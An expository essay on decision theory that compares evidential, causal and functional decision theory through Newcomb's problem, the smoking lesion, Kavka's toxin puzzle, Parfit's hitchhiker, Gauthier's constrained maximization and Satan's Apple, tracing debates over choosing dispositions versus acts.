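# Functional decision theory and the dispute over choosing dispositions rather than acts

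## Newcomb's problem and the two standard decision theories

Decision theory studies what an agent ought to choose, given what she wants and what she believes about the results of her choices. Decision theorists agree about most ordinary choices but disagree about cases in which somebody has predicted what the agent will do and has already acted on the prediction. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT), a recent and contested account of how to choose in such cases, as a rival to the two standard theories. Philosophers had by then argued for decades over the question behind this dispute, which is whether an agent in such a case should ask which act is best now or what sort of chooser it is best to be.

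### Acts, dispositions and policies

An act is what an agent does on one occasion, such as repaying forty dollars on Friday. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way if a certain situation arises. A person can be disposed to repay her debts even if she never borrows money. The disposition can benefit her before she acts on it, because a lender who judges character well may offer her better terms. But once she has spent the loan and Friday comes, repaying only costs her forty dollars, leaving aside her conscience and credit rating. Arguably, then, a disposition can be worth having even when an act it leads to is not worth doing.

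A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, such as paying the supplier if the goods arrive intact and sending them back if they arrive broken. Policies can also be much broader than this. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, defines a "comprehensive strategy" as a function that maps every decision problem to one of the acts available in it, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current degrees of belief, her utilities and her options. An agent can resolve to follow a policy without having the disposition to follow it, and she may not be able to acquire that disposition just by deciding to.

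### Expected utility

The utility of an outcome is a number that represents how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is a weighted average: take each outcome the act might have, multiply its utility by the probability of that outcome if she performs the act, and add up the results. In symbols, for an act a and possible outcomes o,

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o).

Both of the standard theories direct the agent to the act with the highest expected utility. They differ over the small word "if".

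The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the difficulty with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. To use invented numbers, suppose passing is worth 100 units, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 30% to 80%. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and not studying has one of 0.3 × 100 = 30. The student's mistake is to treat his result as independent of whether he studies. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the general rule that the states of the world in a decision table must be independent of the acts.

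A state can depend on an act in two ways. The act can cause the state, or it can be evidence of the state without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, for example, you have better reason to expect heads on the next toss, although the first toss has no effect on the second. Studying for an exam both causes a pass and is evidence of one, so the student need not care which kind of dependence belongs in the formula.

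### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, thought up a case in which it matters a great deal. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about the puzzle from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, and his 1969 article about it set off what the *Journal of Philosophy* called "Newcombmania".

The agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or box B alone ("one-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast her choice. If the predictor expected her to take only box B, she put the million in it; if she expected the agent to take both, she left it empty. The predictor has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this. Treating dollars as units of utility, the possible results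 are these:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people split about evenly over what it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0% favouring taking both boxes and 31.2% taking one.

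Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that the "if" in the formula stands for ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes that she has learned that she performs the act, and asks how probable each outcome is in the light of that news:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a).

Given that she takes one box, the chance that box B is full is 99%, because the predictor is right 99% of the time. Given that she takes two, the chance is 1%. So:

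One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box, and by a wide margin. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the value of one-boxing under EDT as $999,000, but this is a slip, since two pages later they give $990,000 for the same sum under their own theory.) With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. However, the formula requires P(a) to be greater than zero. An agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes cannot condition on taking one, so she has no second value to compare and takes both.

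Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that the "if" should track what the act would bring about. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the thought that a person weighing a major decision rationally asks, of each act open to him, what would happen if he did it. They build the formula from the probabilities of such conditionals. Writing a > o for "if the agent were to do a, then o would come about",

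EU(a) = Σ P(a > o) × U(o).

The predictor made her forecast in the past, and nothing the agent does now can reach back to it. So the probability that box B would be full if she took one box is simply the probability that it is full, and the same goes for taking both. Call that probability p. Then:

One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p.

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000.

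Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is. The agent need not even know how likely it is that the box is full.

A causal decision theorist who knows that she tends to two-box, and knows how accurate the predictor is, will set p at about 1%. She then values two-boxing at $11,000, the same figure that EDT gives. The two theories disagree about the value of one-boxing. EDT values it at $990,000, while she values it at $10,000, because she keeps the chance that the box is full at 1% even when she supposes that she takes only that box.

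Causal decision theorists write their formula in several ways. David Lewis had the agent list the "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She then averages the act's value across the hypotheses, weighted by her confidence in each, and uses the same weights for every act. Another version uses the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate one-boxing, the agent sets the variable for her act to "one box" and recalculates only the variables downstream of it. Pearl writes this operation as do(Act = one box). No arrow runs from her act to the contents of box B, so the chance of a full box stays at p. If V is the value of the outcome and E is its expectation, EDT ranks acts by E(V | Act = a), and CDT ranks them by E(V | do(Act = a)). The Stanford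 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis's calculation and the one from conditionals yield the same recommendation in Newcomb's problem. Any graph that separates the act from the prediction also yields it.

In the philosopher Gallow's summary, a causal decision theorist tries to improve the world she is in, while an evidential decision theorist tries to give herself good news about it.

### The argument from dominance

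One can argue for taking both boxes without using probabilities. An act dominates another if it does better in at least one state of the world and worse in none. In the table of prizes, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the box is full, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it is empty. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, and it seems foolish to choose a dominated act.

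But the student who talked himself out of studying argued the same way, and he was wrong. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the puzzle objected that dominance reasoning assumes the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and that whether the million is in the box is not independent of whether the agent takes one box or two.

A causal decision theorist can accept that some independence condition is necessary and deny that this is the right one. The student's reasoning failed because studying causes passing, whereas taking one box does not cause the million to appear. The same *Scientific American* article asks what one would choose on learning that other people can see into the box from the far side. Suppose one of them is the agent's friend. Whether the friend sees the million or an empty box, she will want the agent to take both boxes. The agent can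 work this out without knowing what the friend sees, and it is odd to go against the wishes of someone who wants what is best for you and knows everything you know and more.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that dominance gives CDT no independent support. Comparing the two rows of the table within a column already means imagining that the act changes while the prediction stays fixed, which is the causal theorist's way of supposing. If the prediction varies with the act, as it does under conditional probability, one-boxing "dominates" by an equally good definition. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the formal argument is not neutral, but this does not show that it has no force. The thought about the friend appeals to people who have never heard of either theory, and somebody who rejects the causal way of supposing still has to explain what is wrong with the friend's advice.

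Some philosophers who hesitate to endorse one-boxing when the predictor is 99% accurate think it is plainly right when the predictor is 100% accurate, since the agent then faces a straight choice between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Howard Sobel, argues that perfect accuracy does not change the structure of the case. The agent who takes one box is certain to get the million, but she would still have had a thousand more if she had taken both.

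Most parties agree that one-boxers end up richer, which is the premise of the "why ain'cha rich?" argument against CDT. A causal decision theorist can accept this premise and even act on it if she learns of the problem before the prediction is made. At that point, becoming the kind of person who takes one box would cause the predictor to fill that box, so CDT recommends it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers this as a way of reconciling the two camps: it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. On this view, an agent who failed to prepare may have made a mistake, but once she faces the boxes she can no longer affect the prediction, and the rational act is to take both.

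If the agent successfully cultivates the disposition CDT recommends, she will leave the $1,000 behind even though she knows that taking it would cost her nothing, and CDT will still count her act as a mistake. Defenders of CDT attribute this to the oddness of the situation. Their opponents think that a theory of rational choice should not condemn an act it advised people to become disposed to perform.

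### The smoking lesion

The larger winnings in Newcomb's problem might incline many people towards EDT, but causal decision theorists have their own counterexample, in which the evidential theorist looks foolish. The dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) lists it as "Fisher's smoking gene problem", after the statistician R. A. Fisher, who had suggested that a common genetic cause might explain why smokers so often get lung cancer.

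In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an arterial lesion causes people both to love smoking and, 99% of the time, to develop a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking itself does not cause cancer. The agent cannot find out or change whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Should she smoke?

Assume for simplicity that the people with the lesion are exactly the people who smoke. Then the probability of escaping cancer is 99% given refraining and 1% given smoking, and EDT's expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem: $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. A follower of EDT therefore refrains. A follower of CDT reasons that her chance of escaping cancer, q, is the same whether or not she smokes. Refraining is worth $1,000,000q and smoking is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000,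 so she smokes.

In this case, most people side with CDT. The agent who refrains gives up a pleasure to avoid a bad sign, but the sign has no effect on what she fears. Causal decision theorists call this "managing the news", a phrase Gallow repeats, because she gets better news about her health without improving it.

Evidential decision theorists answer with the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed. The lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, and an introspective agent can notice this craving, or "tickle", before she chooses. Once she has counted the craving as evidence of the lesion, smoking is no further evidence of it, so she can follow EDT and still smoke.

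Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same defence can yield a version of EDT that two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is a drawback for anyone who liked EDT because it one-boxes. They also agree with Eells that the lesion case is contrived. It requires an agent who does not know her own desires, and a correlation that could not hold among agents like her. If everyone in a population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not indicate who had the lesion. They discuss the example because of its place in the history of the subject, but advise philosophers to drop it.

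The smoking lesion problem owes that place to an argument by Gibbard and Harper, as Yudkowsky and Soares report it. The argument renames the parts of Newcomb's problem. The agent's leaning towards one box or two becomes the absence or presence of the lesion, the prediction becomes the cancer, and a full box becomes survival. The probabilities and payoffs stay the same. In both problems, a process that the agent's act cannot affect determines whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure thousand as well. An agent who reasons consistently should therefore treat the two alike. She may two-box and smoke, as CDT requires, or one-box and refrain, as EDT requires in the absence of a tickle defence, but she may not one-box and smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, arguing that a predictor works out what the agent will decide, whereas a lesion does not. FDT is their attempt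 at a single rule that allows her to one-box and smoke.

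## The case for choosing dispositions, 1978 to 1998: deterrence, the toxin puzzle and Gauthier

Philosophers also reached the question of acts and dispositions without using Newcomb's predictor. Other people can often detect an intention, so an intention, like the borrower's disposition to repay, can help or harm the person who has it even if she never acts on it. Gregory Kavka, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, showed that this causes problems for the theory of rational choice, first in a paper on nuclear weapons.

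### The intention to retaliate

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation whose rival has nuclear weapons. The nation's leaders believe that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will prevent an attack, and that the threat will work only if they mean it, since the rival would probably learn of a bluff through leaks or espionage. But they recognise that if the attack came anyway, they would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Retaliation would punish the people responsible and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but it would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

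Kavka presents the paradoxes he draws from this case as moral. He argues, for example, that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. A parallel problem about rationality also arises. A small country may deter a larger one from invading if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal. The disposition serves the country's aims, although acting on it would not.

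Kavka explains the conflict by saying that a deliberate intention belongs to two actions: it completes the action of forming it and begins the intended action. We can assess it as part of either, usually with the same result, because the main effect of most intentions is that people carry them out. But a deterrent intention also has what Kavka calls "autonomous effects", which occur whether or not anyone carries it out. Having the disposition to carry it out can then be rational in one sense, because it furthers the agent's aims, and irrational in an equally important sense, because it is a disposition to act against her own view of the balance of reasons.

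Kavka argues that a determined leader who pledges to retaliate is only trying to form the intention. If he is rational and still regards the reasons against retaliating as conclusive, he will fail. To succeed, he would have to change what he cares about, for instance by putting himself through re-education that he hopes will make him vengeful. Strategists had already discussed handing control of the weapons to someone known to be vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka adds that the leader's own future self could be that vengeful person, if the leader is willing to corrupt himself.

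Kavka admits that few real situations meet all his conditions, since bluffing is usually a promising alternative. He adds that an agent can try to acquire the intention and bluff if the attempt fails. If the disaster is bad enough, even a small chance of acquiring the intention makes the attempt worthwhile.

### The toxin puzzle

An intention to retaliate is conditional, and if it works, the occasion to act on it never arises. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) removes this complication. An eccentric billionaire will pay the agent a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. A brain scanner that she fully trusts will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink, and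 she is then free to change her mind.

The agent would willingly endure a day's illness for a million dollars, but she does not need to drink the toxin to get the money. If she plans to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, she does not intend to drink the toxin; at most she intends to form that intention. She could solve the problem by arranging that, if she does not drink, a hitman will kill her or her fortune will go to the political party she likes least, but the contract forbids such arrangements. It also forbids her to have a hypnotist implant the intention.

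Kavka also rules out an evidential reason to drink. The agent remembers Newcomb's problem and hopes that earlier recipients of the offer won the million if and only if they drank. But either she is the first to receive it, or past winners drank less often than past losers. In any case, she will know by the afternoon whether she has the money. Drinking will then be neither a cause of her wealth nor evidence of it, so followers of CDT and EDT will both decline to drink.

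According to Kavka, the agent cannot form the intention because intentions are dispositions to act, not commands that people can give themselves at will. These dispositions rest on reasons for acting, which are features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. The million gives her an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. Kavka compares this with being offered a million dollars to believe that the moon is made of cheese. You would want to believe it, but the offer would give you no evidence for it.

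The puzzle does not depend on Kavka's scanner being infallible. Wapner (2024) reports estimates that current lie detectors are right 70% to 80% of the time, both about truthful statements and about lies. At 80% accuracy, an agent who truthfully said she intended to drink could expect $800,000 and one who lied could expect $200,000, so a sincere intention would still be worth $600,000.

Philosophers still disagree about what stops her from forming the intention. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, traces the dispute to the difficulty of identifying the metaphysical or rational constraints on forming an intention by deliberating. Mele, in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, considers what would follow if she could form the intention and act on it. She would drink intentionally with no reason to drink, so philosophers could no longer define an intentional act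 as one done for a reason.

Kavka's explanation also assumes that a reason to drink must come from the drinking itself or its consequences. If the benefits of having intended to drink could also be a reason to drink, the agent would have such a reason, and nothing in Kavka's account would prevent her from forming the intention. The philosopher David Gauthier accepted that these benefits could be a reason to drink.

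### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a more natural case. A traveller's car breaks down at night, and he offers a passing driver a reward for taking him home. He can pay only once he gets there, and he knows paying would be worse for him by then. He never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he cannot lie convincingly, so the driver leaves him in the desert.

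Yudkowsky and Soares add numbers to the story. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot make her pay, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Suppose she has reached the city. If she follows CDT, she keeps the $1,000, because paying cannot affect a rescue that has already happened. If she follows EDT, she also keeps it, even though EDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, the agent does not know whether box B is full, and taking one box is good news about what is in it. In the city, she already knows that the driver rescued her, so the probability of her rescue is 1 whether she pays or not. Learning that she pays would tell her only that she is $1,000 poorer.

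An agent who follows either theory and understands it can work this out while she is still in the desert. If she says that she will pay, she is lying. Assume that the driver is equally good at recognising lies and honest promises. Then an agent who would not pay has a 99% chance of being left behind and a 1% chance of a free ride:

0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

An agent who would pay has a 99% chance of a ride that costs her $1,000, and a 1% chance that the driver wrongly takes her for a liar:

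0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990.

So the disposition to pay is worth $979,010 to the agent, though it may lead her to pay $1,000 when paying no longer gains her anything. Followers of both theories would want her to bind herself in the desert if she could, for example by arranging for her bank to send the money automatically when she arrived, but she has no such arrangement. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the case as equivalent to a Newcomb problem with two transparent boxes.

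### Rational irrationality

Parfit thought that the traveller should acquire the disposition to pay if he can, but that paying would still be irrational. He was discussing the theory that it is most rational to do whatever will be best for oneself. Someone who accepts this theory should want to be able to make credible promises, and so should want to be disposed to keep them even when doing so is worse for him. He should therefore make himself irrational in this respect, which Parfit called "rational irrationality".

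One of Parfit's illustrations comes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so would like the robber to kill them. The robber can no longer get what he wants by making threats, and is likely to leave. It was rational for the man to take the drug, but it does not follow that what he says and does under its influence is rational.

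The example refutes the claim that an act is rational whenever it results from a state that it was rational to produce, but it does not settle whether the hitchhiker should pay. The drug stops the man from deliberating, while the hitchhiker who pays in the city is clear-headed and believes she has a good reason to pay. To prove that she is also irrational, Parfit has to show that this belief is false.

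Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, takes up this point with an opponent who, he says, might be Parfit. He adapts Hume's story of two farmers. Both would do better by helping each other harvest than by harvesting alone, but one farmer's crops are ready a week before the other's. The farmer who needs help first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, where he will have no use for his neighbours' good opinion. Once he has received his neighbour's help, he will gain nothing by returning it. He is also a poor liar, so unless he can sincerely promise to return the help, both will harvest alone.

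Gauthier's opponent might say that the farmer has a reason to return the help, because doing so is part of the best plan he can choose, but a better reason not to. A rational farmer would know this in advance, so he could not make the promise sincerely. The same problem arises if the reason to return the help is stronger when he makes the promise and weaker when he has to keep it, because he can foresee that too. The opponent can therefore only recommend that the farmer convince himself, falsely, that returning the help is rational.

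Gauthier concedes that this position is consistent. He objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating, because a farmer who deliberated correctly would have to get around his own rationality to do well. He thinks we should prefer an account of deliberation that avoids this result, if there is one. His argument will not be decisive for someone who thinks, as Parfit did, that the correct account of rationality may leave rational people worse off.

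### Constrained maximization

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier had drawn the inference that Parfit rejected. As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational for a person to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because having it gives her the highest utility she can practically attain in dealing with them. Once she has acquired the disposition, it is rational for her to act on it. Gauthier hoped this argument would show that people who care only about satisfying their own preferences can still have reason to comply with moral principles.

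His argument concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, defecting against a cooperator gives 1, cooperating with a defector gives 0, mutual defection gives each person u', and mutual cooperation gives each u'', where 0 < u' < u'' < 1.

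A straightforward maximizer always defects. A constrained maximizer cooperates if she expects the other person to cooperate and defects otherwise. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, a constrained maximizer would do better. She would get u'', the payoff from mutual cooperation, from others like her and u', the payoff from mutual defection, from straightforward maximizers, who would get u' from everybody.

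Gauthier allowed that real people are only "translucent", so that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not infallibly. Three probabilities then matter:

- p is the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that, when a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for someone who will cooperate while he recognises her, so that he exploits her.
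- r is the probability that a randomly chosen person is a constrained maximizer.

Take u' as the starting point, since it is what people get when nobody cooperates. A constrained maximizer gains u'' − u' whenever she cooperates successfully and loses u' whenever someone exploits her. A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − u' whenever he exploits someone. Their expected utilities are therefore:

Constrained: u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

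Straightforward: u' + rq(1 − u').

It is better to be a constrained maximizer if rp(u'' − u') is greater than rq(1 − u') + (1 − r)qu'. Dividing both sides by rq(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u')).

The left side is the ratio of successful recognition to exploitation. On the right, the first term reflects what a straightforward maximizer gains by exploiting others, and the second reflects what a constrained maximizer loses when she is exploited. If u' = 1/3, u'' = 2/3 and r = 1/2, the first term is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 and the second is (1/6)/(1/6) = 1, so the threshold is 3. Constrained maximizers must therefore be more than three times as likely to recognize and cooperate with each other as to be exploited by a straightforward maximizer they meet.

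If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, p/q is 4, and a constrained maximizer expects a utility of about 0.43, while a straightforward maximizer expects 0.40. If p falls to 0.6 and q rises to 0.3, p/q is 2, and the constrained maximizer expects about 0.38, while the straightforward maximizer expects about 0.43. The threshold rises as constrained maximizers become rarer. With the same utilities, it equals 1 + 1/r, where r is the proportion of constrained maximizers, so it is 11 if only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer.

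The model assumes that two constrained maximizers either recognise each other or both defect, but one might cooperate with another who fails to recognise her. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) revises the argument to allow for this accidental exploitation, but then finds a more serious fault in it. The argument arguably works only for one person joining a population of simple rule-followers, because it treats r as fixed. If the others are also rational and choosing their own dispositions, she cannot take their choices as given.

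Even if the condition holds, it shows only that constrained maximization is a good disposition to have. Parfit could accept the calculation and still say that a constrained maximizer acts irrationally when she cooperates. Gauthier needed the premise that if a disposition is rational to choose, the acts that express it are rational to perform.

### Threats that have failed

If that premise holds for promises, it seems to hold for threats too, and Gauthier had accepted this consequence in a 1984 article on deterrence. To use invented numbers, suppose a nation would lose 100 units in a nuclear attack and another 900 if it retaliated. Without a sincere threat to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 50%, so the expected loss is 50. With a sincere threat, the chance falls to 1% and the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so making the threat is the better choice. On Gauthier's earlier view, if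 the attack then came, it would be rational for the nation's leaders to retaliate, because it had been rational to form the intention, and they had allowed for the possibility of an attack when they formed it.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier withdrew this claim but kept most of the theory behind it. He still held that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it leads her to choose and those it makes possible. An agent whose way of deliberating would lead her to keep a promise can make it sincerely, and so gains an option that other people lack. But he now limited which commitments she should honour.

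Promises show the limit most clearly. Suppose someone promises to meet an acquaintance no matter what, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Gauthier thinks she should break the promise. But if she offers $100 for something that the owner would have sold for $50, he thinks she should still pay, because otherwise nobody who understood how she deliberates would trade with her. In both cases she should compare how her life will go if she keeps her word with how it would have gone if she had made no commitment. She should keep her word if doing so is at least as good, and otherwise do whatever is now best for her.

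By this test the hitchhiker should pay, since losing $1,000 is much better than dying in the desert. The agent in the toxin puzzle should drink, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Gauthier says his critics think it mad to drink the toxin, while he thinks it mad not to be the sort of person who would. He argues that an agent would willingly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth ready to deliver the toxin in the morning, if this would convince the billionaire. He concludes that it must be better for her simply to make up her mind to drink and avoid the unpleasant night. But his opponent disputes only whether it would be rational to drink, not whether making up her mind to do so would be worth a million dollars.

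A failed threat does not pass the test. If the leaders in the example retaliate, they lose 1,000 units, but if they had never made the threat, they would have lost at most 100. Retaliating would therefore be irrational, and since they can foresee this, they cannot sincerely make the threat.

Gauthier treats promises and threats differently because an agent whose threat has failed now knows that committing herself has made her life go worse, however sensible the threat seemed when she made it. By contrast, when the hitchhiker has to pay, her promise has worked as she hoped.

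Gauthier recognised that this solution has a drawback when a promise is a good bet but could turn out badly. In his example, a farmer has an 80% chance of getting 8 units from mutual help and a 20% chance of getting 0, while doing without help is worth 5. Mutual help has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so the farmer would do well to promise to return his neighbour's help whatever happens. But if he is unlucky, he will be worse off than if he had made no promise, and Gauthier's test will release him from it. The neighbour, who can foresee this, expects only 8 units from helping and can get 9 by not helping, so she does not help.

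Gauthier tries to recover some of these benefits by having the agent commit to a general policy. A firm might adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. If a threat fails, the firm should ask whether it would still be better off carrying it out than if it had never had the policy. It may be, because the policy's other successes can make up for the loss. A policy cannot justify an "apocalyptic" threat, however, because carrying it out would do the agent more harm than the policy had done her good. Gauthier admits that his theory rules out such a threat for a rational agent, even though making it might be exactly what would save her. He sees no way to avoid this, because an agent's expectations change over time and no account of reasons can make her choices look best from every point in her life.

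The result is an uneasy compromise. Gauthier lets the agent take the past into account, which a defender of the standard theories would not, so the hitchhiker's rescue gives her a reason to pay once she is in the city. But he does not let her judge entirely from her earlier point of view, because she would then carry out the failed threat. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the 1994 article as a forerunner of FDT, but Gauthier's earlier view of threats is closer to theirs. An agent who acts as she would ideally have bound herself to act would retaliate in the nuclear example, because binding herself to retaliate would have reduced her expected loss from 50 to 10.

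Critics have attacked the step from intention to act in both versions. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that even if it is rational to intend to drink the toxin, that does not make it rational to drink it. MacIntosh, in a later paper, claims that Gauthier's theories end up permitting the same acts as the standard theory, so neither promises nor threats are rational under them. He thinks both can be rational, but only if the agent changes her aims. A prisoner who wants to cooperate must come to care more about keeping promises than about getting a short prison sentence. Keeping the promise then serves her aims at the time, so it can be rational under the standard theory. This resembles the self-corruption Kavka described, except that MacIntosh considers the change of aims fully rational.

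### Resolute choice and Bratman's objection

Edward McClennen reached a position close to Gauthier's by studying plans that an agent carries out over time. His book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) contrasts two kinds of chooser. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what she will want to do at each later stage and rejects any plan she would not then want to continue. In the desert, she rejects the plan of promising and paying because she foresees that she will not want to pay. A "resolute" chooser adopts the plan that is best overall and follows it, even at stages where she would choose differently if she were starting afresh.

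McClennen therefore gave up a principle that most decision theorists take for granted, often called separability. It says that an agent partway through a plan should evaluate her remaining options as if the plan were starting there. Under separability, the hitchhiker in the city would decide just as a stranger at a cash machine would if given the chance to give away $1,000. McClennen's main argument for resolute choice was practical. A resolute agent does not have to spend resources on devices to bind herself, and she can complete plans that a sophisticated agent has to abandon. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both McClennen and Gauthier for the connection they draw between rationally forming an intention and rationally carrying it out.

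Michael Bratman disagreed with Gauthier about the toxin puzzle, although he too believed that plans can give an agent reason to resist what she currently prefers. Meacham lists both men, along with McClennen, as offering an alternative to standard decision theory. Bratman set out his objection most fully in "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention", an essay in a 1998 volume in Kavka's memory. He argued that when the time comes to act, an agent controls only what she does from then on. By then the million is either in her account or not, so a plan that once served her well cannot make it sensible to drink the toxin when she gains nothing by drinking it.

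Bratman thought that it can be rational for an agent to stick to a plan against her present preference if she expects to regret abandoning it. He described a pianist who performs after dinner and whose friend offers him good wine every evening. Before dinner he prefers to stay sober and play well, but when the wine appears he prefers to drink it. He knows that by the end of the evening he will regret drinking it or be glad that he refused. The agent with the toxin expects no such regret. If she pours it away, then at the end of the day she will be healthy, just as rich, and pleased with her decision.

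All parties accept that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to do something that will be worse for you when you do it. Kavka and Parfit hold that the act itself is still irrational. In 1986 Gauthier argued that if the disposition is rational, so is the act. By 1994 he held this only for cases where the agent still expects, by acting, to do at least as well as if she had never committed herself. For McClennen, a resolute chooser is rational to complete a plan because it was the best one available when she adopted it. Bratman holds that completing it is rational only if she would later regret abandoning it. The hitchhiker who keeps her $1,000 will not regret it unless she minds having cheated the driver, so on Bratman's view her earlier plan gives her no reason to pay.

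## Binding oneself, and acting as if one had, 2004 to 2012

If the hitchhiker arranges in the desert for her bank to pay the driver, she has nothing left to decide when she reaches the city. Decision theorists call this kind of irrevocable advance commitment "binding". People often have no way to bind themselves, and some suffer as a result. Philosophers disagree about whether to blame the situation or the decision theory these people follow.

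In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, published in *Mind* in 2004, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) blame the situation. The paper collects puzzles about people who accept a series of offers that each look good and end up worse off than if they had refused them all. In one, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. As he comes out of Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell. He accepts every such offer and spends eternity in Hell. He makes an ordinary mistake by never asking himself which later offers he will accept. The paper's hardest case concerns someone who does ask this.

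### Satan's Apple

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She eats whichever pieces she takes. If she takes finitely many, she stays in the Garden of Eden, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her for greed.

In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Satan offers them faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to Eve, and she loses 10 units if she is expelled. If she takes the first n pieces and then stops, she gets 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which is 0.5 for one piece and just over 0.999 for ten. She gets 0 if she declines every piece and 1 − 10 = −9 if she takes them all.

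Satan urges her to consider one piece at a time. Let x be the total size of the other pieces she takes. Then the first piece makes this difference to her:

| | She takes finitely many others | She takes infinitely many others |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first piece | x + 1/2 | x + 1/2 − 10 |
| Decline the first piece | x | x − 10 |

Taking the first piece leaves Eve half a unit better off in either column, so it dominates declining. The same is true of every other piece, although the gains get smaller. She is persuaded, takes them all, and loses her place in the Garden.

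Suppose first that Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Satan's reasoning is then invalid. They compare it with choosing clothes for a party. If your green trousers go better than your other trousers with anything else you might wear, you should wear an outfit that includes them, because you could improve any other outfit by changing the trousers. But this inference assumes that some outfit is best, as one must be if you have finitely many. Eve has no best selection of pieces, since she could improve any finite selection by adding one more. It would be absurd for rationality to require her to take every piece when she would do better to take none. With infinitely many options, then, she may leave out a piece even though taking it dominates leaving it out.

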